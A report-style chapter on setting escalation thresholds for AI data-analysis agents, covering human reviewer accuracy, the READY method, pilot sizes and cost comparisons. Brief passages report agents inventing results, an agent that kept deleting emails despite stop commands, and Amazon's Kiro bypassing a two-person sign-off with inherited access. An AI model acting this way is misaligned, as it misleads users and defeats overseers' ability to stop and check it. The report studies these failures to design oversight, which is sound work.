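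Agents vary in the same way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents analysed four research questions while playing personas with opposing views, and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI agent had written them. They judged analyses on both sides of every question to be free of major methodological errors.

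A careful reviewer would therefore approve whichever of these analyses arrived first. Having a person take over wouldn't settle which analysis is right either, because that person would add one more defensible answer. Suppose the shop's manager asks whether free delivery raises sales. One analyst might compare weeks with and without the offer, while another might compare customers who used it with customers who didn't. A person is most useful here before the run, deciding which comparison answers the manager's question, or afterwards, comparing several analyses.

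Some differences between agents' analyses are clear faults. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated the published football findings from memory instead of analysing the data. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full record of every run, including code and intermediate output, to check whether the reported numbers came from the data.

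### Hard cases are hard for people too

Rules that send the hardest cases to people are based on the assumption that people handle those cases better. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people with an AI system, which was tested on 277 rear-end collisions in the United States. For each collision, the system had to identify the striking vehicle, the struck vehicle, and the correct data record for each vehicle. The records come from in-car devices that store speed and braking for the last five to ten seconds before a crash.

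In 238 simple cases, each collision matched a single record, and in the other 39 it matched several, which could overlap in time or contradict each other. The human comparison came from two researchers with more than three years' experience in traffic safety but no formal training in reconstructing accidents.

| | AI system | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 238 simple cases | 100% | 100% |
| 39 complex cases | 100% | 92.31% (72 of 78 judgements) |
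| Time per complex case | 23–44 seconds | 6.5 minutes |

The system's score covers five runs of every case with each of three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro). If a company had sent the 39 cases to one of these researchers because they were labeled "complex", it would have paid for more than four hours of work and received about three wrong answers, while the AI system gave no wrong answers by the study's own scoring.

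The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the two researchers who judged the complex cases separately then agreed on the reference answers together. Their 92.31% therefore measures how often their first answers matched their later consensus, and an error that they both made and never noticed would count as correct. They also used another language model, GPT-o1, to point out possible conflicts, which could have drawn the consensus towards answers that language models tend to give. The methods section describes human review only for the complex cases. For the simple ones, a script compared the AI system's output with the case records. Six errors in 78 judgements are also compatible with a true error rate of about 4% to 16%.

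The AI system also made four errors in 1,170 runs in a further test on the complex cases with the same instructions. When Xu and colleagues removed five rules for choosing between records, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got one record wrong in all ten runs of one case. The system followed a fixed sequence of prompts and did not write or run code, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate an agent would be if it had to find and join the data itself.

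Trained accident investigators might have matched it, much as the specialists in the causal-inference contest were more consistent than the model. The relevant comparison is between the agent and the analyst who would receive the case, and calling that analyst an "expert" doesn't show how well they would do.

### People who check an agent's analysis

The reader of an agent's report is often a manager rather than an analyst. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to look for flaws in eight Llama 3.1 70B analyses of a television maker's sales. None had worked in programming or data science. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

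The participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could lead to a bad decision. In one task, the model had to find how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the season, although it is common knowledge in marketing that holidays matter. They were better at spotting wrong steps than missing ones, and a reviewer who checks a list of tenancies row by row has the same weakness. Some participants also objected to correct steps.

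A clearer layout helped people notice the simplest flaw. Virk and Liu showed 18 similar people new analyses divided into steps. Eight of the nine who saw this version of the pricing task noticed that the model had tested only one price. When the layout also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. On four of the eight tasks, however, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. These groups are tiny, and the participants read only a written description, without code or data.

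Analysts have more ways to check. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) summarises a study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 analysts could look at an explanation, the code, charts and interactive tables. Those comfortable with code read it, while others relied on the explanation, or went back to the original data when they weren't sure where an intermediate result came from. Two reviewers may therefore look at different evidence and miss different errors.

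People miss many spreadsheet errors even when they can see every formula. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, reviewers caught an average of 60% of the errors, according to Panko. In one experiment, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 60% found the simplest, and nobody found all 14. In another, experienced reviewers worked faster than inexperienced ones but caught no more errors. Software inspectors working alone catch 20–40% of errors, which is why companies that inspect code formally use teams.

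The earlier cost example assumed that reviewers catch 70% of wrong answers. If they catch 60%, reviewing the medium tier costs 0.82 per task instead of 0.71, still less than accepting every answer (1.20) or having a faultless person take over (1). If they catch only 30%, review costs 1.15, more than having the faultless person take over. But if that person gets 5% of the analyses wrong, takeover costs 1.5. Review costs 1.16 if reviewers make errors at the same rate when they redo an analysis, so it is again the cheapest option, though only slightly cheaper than accepting every answer.

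A reviewer also has to make different mistakes from the agent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures for spotting laboratory hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the researcher simply adopts the assistant's verdict, the share they miss rises to 30%. At the shop, an analyst who shares the agent's assumption that every order goes out in one parcel will approve its March total however long the review lasts.

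People seem prone to this kind of agreement. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* cites research in which participants gave more weight to an AI system's wrong estimates when these matched their own initial errors. A 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggests that seeing the AI's work can make people less accurate than they would be alone. The researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who could use GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

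The experiment used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but it still bears on how an analyst should take over. On a task that the agent usually fails, the analyst should probably start from the request and the data, and look at the agent's answer only after reaching one. This takes more work than correcting a draft, but it produces a second answer that doesn't depend on the first.

### Where deployed agents stop for a person

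Many companies involve a person routinely, without waiting for signs of trouble. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. They focused on 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot. Developers reported how many steps 60 of these systems ran before a person intervened. For 68% of the 60 it was at most ten steps, and for 47% it was fewer than five. One hard DABstep question needs at least six steps, so many of these agents would stop for a person before finishing it.

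Developers said they set the limit because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and runs took time, so it doesn't mean that agents failed after ten steps. Most of the teams interviewed had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. They reported more wrong results as tasks became more complex, especially when a system had to combine different kinds of data, and this often led them to add a human check.

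Some teams had a second model score its confidence in each answer and send the low-confidence ones to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The teams needed that sample to estimate how many high-confidence answers were wrong.

Few teams could say whether their experts did better than the agent. Only 39% of those surveyed had compared the agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. Feedback can also arrive late, as it does for a team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals and which learns about errors through financial losses or delays for patients. In 74% of the systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, people judged whether the output was right. A team that grades its agent by its experts' opinion can't use the same grades to measure how often the experts are wrong.

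Users' preferences about when an agent should stop are similarly limited, because errors they never noticed would not have shaped those preferences. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers in November and found that 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want checks where they had seen agents go wrong.

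### How often users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, checked fewer actions in advance than new users but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. The study covers millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next stop. The share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step rose with experience from about 20% to more than 40%.

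Users interrupt agents for reasons other than errors, so the interruption rate doesn't measure the error rate. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% users had enough help to continue without the agent or wanted to take the next step themselves. This last group comes closest to takeover, but it includes people who had already got what they needed.

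People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's public API, they were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A rule that sends harder work to people would produce the opposite pattern. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. It can't tell from its data whether a person reviewed the final result elsewhere.

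In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users objected mostly after the agent had stopped. They interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Code written with more human involvement introduced fewer security weaknesses: 0.12 per 1,000 added lines when people worked alone, 0.15 when people and agents worked together, and 0.47 when agents wrote the code almost unaided. Users may leave different kinds of project to the agent, so less human involvement may not explain the whole gap.

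None of these logs records the errors that users accepted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and counts a problem only if the developer corrected the agent. If the developer fixed the problem without mentioning it, or never noticed it, the session looks successful. When a data-analysis agent makes an error that causes no visible failure, it would be even harder to detect in such logs.

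People who know the subject seem better able to rescue a failing run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, novices in the subject reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, such as which reconciliation rules an accounting script must enforce, rather than programming skill. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and deep mastery added little more.

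Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. Verified success required hard evidence, such as a passing test or the user's explicit confirmation. About 80% of troubled sessions with experts ended in at least partial success. The result still supports having an analytics team send a difficult question about refunds to someone who knows how the shop handles them, even if a colleague writes better code.

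### Handovers that fail

A capable person can't help if the handover comes too late or doesn't work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents. It separates low-autonomy cases, in which the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, from high-autonomy cases, in which the agent took the lead. One incident can involve several failures.

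| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| The error was visible, but there was no time to act | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

In one of the 42 failed interventions, an agent kept deleting a Meta director's emails after she sent stop commands from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. In another, an agent at an Australian telecommunications firm kept sending technicians to the wrong jobs while staff tried to stop it.

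An agent can also bypass the person. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights when it took on a bug, which let it skip the two-person sign-off that such changes normally require. It took a service offline for about 13 hours. A company that wants an analyst to approve figures before they reach the board should therefore have separate software block the report until the analyst signs, because an instruction in the agent's prompt can't enforce that.

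Undetected errors are the greater concern for data analysis. A wrong figure usually does no harm until somebody uses it, so a reviewer has time to act, but nothing alerts them to the error. Deloitte delivered a report, produced with the help of GPT-4o, to an Australian government department for A$440,000. It contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found these errors after publication.

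These counts can't be turned into failure rates because nobody knows how many handovers succeeded. Wang and colleagues collected incidents that somebody had noticed and reported, many of which involved chatbots. Such a collection would almost never include small errors in internal reports.

Even a successful handover may come long after the original mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the first error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of these errors came within the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure typically followed after a further two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure appeared, but agents rarely acted on it.

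An analyst who takes over when the run fails and continues from the agent's last step may therefore build on the same mistake. Going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the agent had a faulty plan or rule that it would have followed again. The analyst needs the original request, the agent's early assumptions and the raw data more than its latest table. An AI model traced the mistakes, and the runs came from general question-answering and software tasks, so the proportions may differ for data analysis.

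### What analysts report

Surveys can reach analysts whose work never appears in public incident reports or laboratory logs. Grambow, Desai and colleagues (2025) surveyed biostatisticians at Duke and Stanford in September and October 2024 for *Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research*. Of the 41 who answered a question about errors, 29 (71%) said they had encountered wrong answers from a language model that could have had significant consequences if nobody had caught them.

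One model swapped the exposure and the outcome when interpreting an odds ratio, which changes the meaning of the result. Others invented programming functions or wrote meeting minutes that included topics nobody had discussed. The biostatisticians caught such errors by using what they already knew, checking other sources, running the code on test data or reading the output closely. One noticed wrong variable names only while preparing to explain the work to a colleague.

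The 71% is a share of people, not of answers. If each person had asked ten questions, roughly 70% of them would have received at least one seriously wrong answer if the models gave such answers about 12% of the time. With 100 questions each, a rate of 1.2% would have produced the same result. Grambow and colleagues did not count the questions, so the survey result could have come from a poor model that people used rarely or a good one that they used every day.

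Only a third of the 208 eligible biostatisticians responded, and those who did were probably more interested in LLMs than their colleagues. They used models from 2024, often for writing and explanations rather than complete analyses. The survey can't measure how many errors they missed. The 12 who reported no serious error may have used the models for safer work or been worse at noticing errors.

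## Choosing a threshold for one workflow and testing it

To set an escalation threshold, a company needs error rates for its own agent, reviewers and requests. Published benchmarks and surveys can't supply these, so the company has to run a trial. In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published a method for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It covers one workflow at a time, such as monthly sales reports, and produces a rule for which answers a person must review.

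### From a definition of success to a frozen rule

The company first defines success. For the shop's monthly report, it could require only the right total, or also require code that counts each order once. The stricter definition makes sense if the same program will run again next month.

It then runs the agent on cases drawn from the real workload, grades each result, and saves the grade along with the cost and the routing signal the rule will use, such as the agent's stated confidence. It should also record how each run ended. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A simple check of the log would be enough to send such an answer to a person.

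Next, the company splits the cases at random into two halves and tries thresholds on one half. If people review only finished answers, the company can use the saved grades to see which errors each threshold would have let through, without running the agent again. If people can step in during a run, they change what the agent does next, so the company has to run the agent again for each version of the rule.

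For each threshold, the company estimates the reliability R of the agent and reviewers together:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

Here c is the coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the answers accepted without review, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end with a right answer. Suppose the company accepts 70% of answers, 82% of those are right, and reviewers succeed on 90% of the rest. Then:

R = 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.844

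Out of every 100 answers, about 16 are still wrong. Nearly 13 of those are answers that nobody reviewed.

The company picks the cheapest threshold that reaches the target reliability. If every review costs the same, that is the threshold with the fewest reviews. READY takes the target as given, so the company still has to work out how much reliability it needs, based on the cost of errors.

The company then freezes the rule and tests it on the other half of the cases. It needs unseen cases because the threshold that scores best on one set usually does so partly by luck. The rule passes only if the lower confidence bound on R meets the target. Suppose the rule in the example accepts 262 of 375 unseen cases, and 215 of those are right. The 95% lower bound on the accuracy of accepted answers is about 78%, which puts the lower bound on R at about 81%. The rule passes for a target of 80% but fails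 for 82%, even though the estimate of R is 84%. After a failure, the company can't adjust the threshold and retest it on the same cases, because they are no longer unseen.

### Sixteen systems on 750 clinical audits

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on their clinical audits. For each case, the agent searched the patient's record, answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and stated its confidence. All the systems answered the same cases, 375 for choosing the threshold and 375 for testing it. Chatrath and colleagues didn't have clinicians review the answers, but assumed that a review would produce the right verdict 90% of the time.

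The table gives results for five systems with a target of 76%. Unaided accuracy comes from the first half of the cases and the other figures from the second half.

| System | Unaided accuracy | Share reviewed | Reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
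| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5 because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.60 against 0.68). Across the 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated, so a company can't infer one from the other.

GLM-5.2 needed the least review, and its reliability on the unseen cases was just above the target. Its rule still failed because the lower bound was below 76%. Even perfect reviewers couldn't have made it pass, since they would have seen only about one case in nine.

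Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, which left few possible thresholds. The only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a person for review.

Most of the rules in the table ended up well above the 76% target. One reason is that Chatrath and colleagues required each threshold to beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules passed with this margin, compared with 46% without it. The other reason is the gaps between possible thresholds. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had a better confidence signal, but it needed review on 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary. The amount of review at a single target is therefore only a rough guide to which system is better.

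Stated confidence was a weak signal even for the better systems. Sonnet 5's accuracy was 72.5% across all cases and 83.7% on the half where it was most confident. GPT-5.4's was 72.8% and 79.2%. None of the 16 systems exceeded 83.7% on its most confident half, so a hospital that wanted 90% accuracy from unreviewed answers could not have left half of these audits to any of them.

### The assumption about reviewers

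The reviewers' assumed success rate also limits what the whole system can achieve. Accepted answers were less than 90% accurate at every threshold in the trial, so R could never exceed 90%, even with every case reviewed. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other assumptions, using 31 targets of up to 85% for each system.

| Assumed reviewer success | Average share reviewed | Highest target met with some answers unreviewed |
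|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | At least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | At least 85% |

With reviewers at 80%, 311 of the 496 rules sent every case to people. The lower bounds in the trial don't account for uncertainty about the reviewers, so they are too optimistic if the reviewers' true rate might be below 90%.

A company can calculate how often its reviewers must succeed for a rule to pass. The minimum is 68% for Sonnet 5's rule and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna's. Suppose 40% of the answers sent for review are wrong, and reviewers catch and correct 60% of those, the average detection rate in the spreadsheet experiments. Counting the 60% of answers that were already right, their success rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%, which is enough for Sonnet 5's rule but not for Luna's.

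Measuring the rate at which reviewers catch errors is better than assuming it. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the UK government's guidance on checking analysis, describes training sessions in which staff examine a sabotaged model. A company could similarly plant known errors in the agent's answers and count how many its reviewers find.

The definition of success can change the results as much as the reviewers do. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's investigation had a disqualifying fault, sometimes even though its verdict was correct. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the average share reviewed rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the share rose from about 38% to 100% for two Gemini Flash models. A company that grades only final answers may therefore leave an agent to do work for which its methods are unsound.

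### Testing a difficulty tier with a pilot

A rule based on difficulty tiers needs a similar test. The company takes a random sample of past requests from each tier, runs the agent on them and has people grade the answers. It then calculates how high each tier's true error rate could plausibly be.

A pilot without errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of n tasks in a row without an error is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

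(1 − q)^n = 0.05

With 59 tasks, the bound q is about 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 tasks. Dividing three by the number of tasks gives nearly the same bounds.

If the agent makes errors in the pilot, the company needs more tasks to establish the same bound.

| Errors in the pilot | Tasks for a 10% bound | Tasks for a 5% bound | Tasks for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
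| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

A pilot that allows no errors will reject many good agents. An agent that is right 97% of the time has only a 17% chance of completing 59 tasks without an error. If the company's cut-off is 90% accuracy, it needs an upper bound of 10% on the error rate. The same agent would then have a 41% chance of passing a 29-task pilot that allows no errors, and an 81% chance of passing a 76-task pilot that allows up to three. The company has to fix the number of tasks in advance, because adding tasks whenever the agent makes an error would give a tier with too high an error rate several chances to pass.

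Suppose the company tests 100 tasks from each of the three tiers, and the agent makes errors at the rates used in the earlier examples. The table gives 95% lower and upper bounds on each true error rate.

| Tier | Errors in 100 tasks | Plausible error rate | Below the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 1–8% | Yes |
| Medium | 12 | 7–19% | Unclear |
| Hard | 40 | 32–49% | No |

The company can accept the agent's answers in the easy tier. In the medium tier, the pilot doesn't show whether the true error rate is above or below 10%, so people should keep reviewing those answers, which will also produce more graded results. In the hard tier, the error rate is far above the limit, and a person should take over unless reviewers catch nearly every error.

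These bounds assume that the tasks are independent. A pilot made of variations on a few questions, like DABstep's hard tier, provides much less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. The bounds also assume that the pilot resembles daily use. The person or program that will sort requests into tiers in daily use should therefore sort the pilot's requests too, so that the error rates include the effect of sorting mistakes.

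The company has no error rate for requests that fit none of the tiers, so it should give them to a person by default. *The AQuA Book* also asks for more checking of untried methods and expects confidence in them to grow with repeated testing. Irons and colleagues reviewed research suggesting that routine tasks suit automation, while missing information or a poorly understood problem is a reason to keep a person involved. They suggest that the person and the AI work together on new problems for which neither has a ready solution. For example, an analyst could choose the method and have the agent collect the data.

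If the same kind of request keeps coming up, the company can define a new tier for it and run a pilot. Adding these requests to an existing tier would change that tier's error rate without anyone noticing.

People should also keep doing a few of the tasks the agent handles well. Irons and colleagues cite advice against full automation where workers need to retain the skill to do the job by hand. A person who has not been involved in the work may also know too little about it to take over when the agent fails. If somebody grades these tasks, the company also learns how often its own analysts make mistakes.

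### Four policies at their strongest

A company can base its rule on tiers, a signal about each answer, or both, or it can have people review everything. For a fair comparison, each policy should use the cheapest action for every group of answers it can distinguish.

Suppose the three tiers are equally common and have the error rates above. As before, an uncaught error costs 10, takeover by a faultless analyst costs 1 and a review costs 0.27. In every tier, the signal flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so it is more informative than stated confidence was in the clinical trial. The table gives the average cost per task when reviewers catch 70% of errors and when they catch 90%.

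| Policy | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| By tier | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| By signal | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| By tier and signal | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Review of everything | 0.95 | 0.62 |

Under the tier rule, the company accepts the agent's answers on easy tasks, reviews its answers on medium ones, and gives hard tasks to people. If the company uses only the signal, people take over the flagged tasks and review all the others, because 9% of the unflagged answers are still wrong. Which policy costs less depends on how good the reviewers are.

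Using both the difficulty tier and the flag costs least, whether reviewers catch 70% or 90% of errors. In the easy tier, people review only the flagged answers. In the medium tier, they take over the flagged tasks and review the rest. In the hard tier, they take over every task if reviewers catch 70% of errors. If reviewers catch 90%, they can take over only the flagged tasks and review the rest.

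If the company knows the error rates, combining task difficulty with the signal can't cost more than using either alone, because the company could always ignore the other. But learning those rates takes a larger pilot. Only about 12% of easy tasks are flagged, so collecting 29 flagged ones takes about 250 easy tasks. The table also assumes that reviewers catch unflagged errors as well as flagged ones. If reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the signal, the two policies that use the signal will cost more than the table suggests.

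Reviewing everything is the most expensive policy in this example, but with good reviewers it costs only slightly more than the rule by tier. It is a sensible policy for the first weeks because it needs no tiers or signal, and every review adds a graded answer. Reviewers will grade a wrong answer as correct if they miss the error, so a second person should recheck a sample.

The clinical trial allows a partial comparison with real answers. If a review costs 1, an error costs 10 and reviewers succeed 90% of the time, reviewing every case costs 2.0 per case. With the thresholds that Chatrath and colleagues chose for an 80% target, relying on stated confidence costs about 1.6 with Sonnet 5, a fifth less, and just under 2.0 with GPT-5.4, although the two systems are equally accurate.

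Chatrath and colleagues also tested a rule that sent every "can't tell" verdict to review and applied a confidence threshold to the "yes" and "no" verdicts. The rule sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The "can't tell" verdicts were right only 49% of the time, against 76% for the others. Confidence was still informative within each type of verdict, which suggests that a company gains from using both confidence and verdict type.

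The advantage was less clear at equal reliability. To reach 80% reliability, the combined rule needed slightly less review on average but more for 10 of the 16 systems. The category was also the agent's own verdict, which isn't known before the run, so this is only indirect evidence about difficulty tiers.

### Adding the consequences of an error

Difficulty measures how likely an error is, but not how much harm it would do. *The AQuA Book* bases the amount of checking on both. Analysts can rarely change the effect of an error, so they reduce the risk mainly by making errors less likely. If the risk is high, they must consider new checks or, if those aren't possible, stopping the work or transferring the risk. At medium risk, the person who commissioned the analysis has to agree before it goes ahead.

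An early draft of that chapter, The AQuA Book's *Proportionality*, has no official status but gives an example of rating risk. In it, an error with critical effects is a medium risk even if it is highly unlikely, and a high risk once it is a realistic possibility. An error with minor effects becomes a medium risk only if it is highly likely.

The cost rule leads to a similar pattern. Each cell in the next table gives the cheapest option, using the same three tiers and assuming that reviewers still catch 70% of errors and analysts get 2% of tasks wrong.

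| Tier | Error costs 2 (informal chat) | Error costs 10 (routine report) | Error costs 100 (board paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Accept | Accept | Review |
| Medium | Accept | Review | Take over |
| Hard | Accept, barely | Take over | Take over |

The company can therefore accept an agent's answer to a hard question in an informal chat, but it needs to review even an easy calculation for the board. For board papers, accepting easy answers without review would be cheaper than reviewing them only if the error rate were below about 0.4%. The company would need about 750 tasks without an error to establish that, and few companies have that many graded analyses of this kind.

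A takeover isn't enough protection for the board paper either, so a second person should check the work. If analysts get 2% of tasks wrong, a takeover has an expected cost of 3, and their own errors account for 2 of that. *The AQuA Book* lets the analyst test the work but always requires somebody else to approve the checks. Even official checks can fail, as when the UK Department for Education's quality assurance didn't detect an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25.

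Read strictly, *The AQuA Book* requires someone to check all official analysis. It allows lighter checks when analysts repeat the same analysis, with a focus on the code version and each run's data and settings. Such checks could suit recurring reports that an agent produces with a tested program.

The US drug regulator issued *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (FDA, 2025) as a draft in January 2025. The draft rates a model's risk by combining the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence. In its first example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because both the consequence and the influence are high. In its second example, a model checks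 how full vials of a drug are. A mistake could also have serious consequences, but staff measure a sample from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and brings the risk down to medium.

A company can therefore reduce the risk by adding independent evidence, even without improving the agent. The shop could compare the March total with its bank receipts, where a 14% gap would be hard to miss. The draft covers AI used in decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, so it applies to ordinary business analysis only by analogy.

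The FDA also recommends stricter pass marks for higher-risk models. If a person is involved, it wants developers to test the person and the AI together, which the clinical-audit trial did not do.

### When to test again

A rule that passes READY's test has passed only for the agent version and kind of workload tested. Which steps the company has to repeat depends on which of these has changed.

| Change | What to do |
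|---|---|
| Cost of errors or reviews, or the target | Recalculate the rule from saved results and test any new threshold on unseen cases |
| Definition of success | Regrade the saved runs, if they contain the necessary information |
| Model, prompt, tools or data sources | Run the agent again and repeat the whole procedure |
| Kinds of request | Collect new cases and repeat the whole procedure |

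A small model upgrade can change the right threshold. GPT-5.5 was only three percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.4 in the clinical trial, but it needed review 21.3% of the time instead of 39.2%. A company that keeps its old threshold after an upgrade may waste reviewers' time or let through more errors.

If the share of hard requests doubles, the error rates within each tier can stay the same. In that case, a company with a rule for each tier only has to recalculate its total cost and the time its analysts need. If the company instead uses a single confidence threshold for all tasks, the accuracy of accepted answers may fall. In the earlier example, a fall from 82% to 72% would reduce reliability from 84.4% to 77.4%.

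The rule by tier needs a new pilot when the tasks inside a tier change. For example, if the shop starts selling abroad, its monthly total looks as easy as before, but the amounts are now in two currencies, which the old pilot didn't test.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, for example when another team alters a table. *The AQuA Book* suggests setting a date after which somebody must refresh or review the data. The FDA recommends monitoring performance continually, with a plan that sets how often to check and what triggers a new test. READY doesn't cover monitoring, but a simple way for a company to detect a drop in performance is to have people grade a random sample of the accepted answers.

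Suppose people grade 20 answers from the easy tier each week, and three or more errors trigger a new pilot. If the error rate stays at 3%, this rule will cause about one false alarm a year. If it rises to 15%, the alarm has a 60% chance of going off in the first week and an 84% chance within two weeks. After an alarm, people should review the whole tier until the agent passes again.
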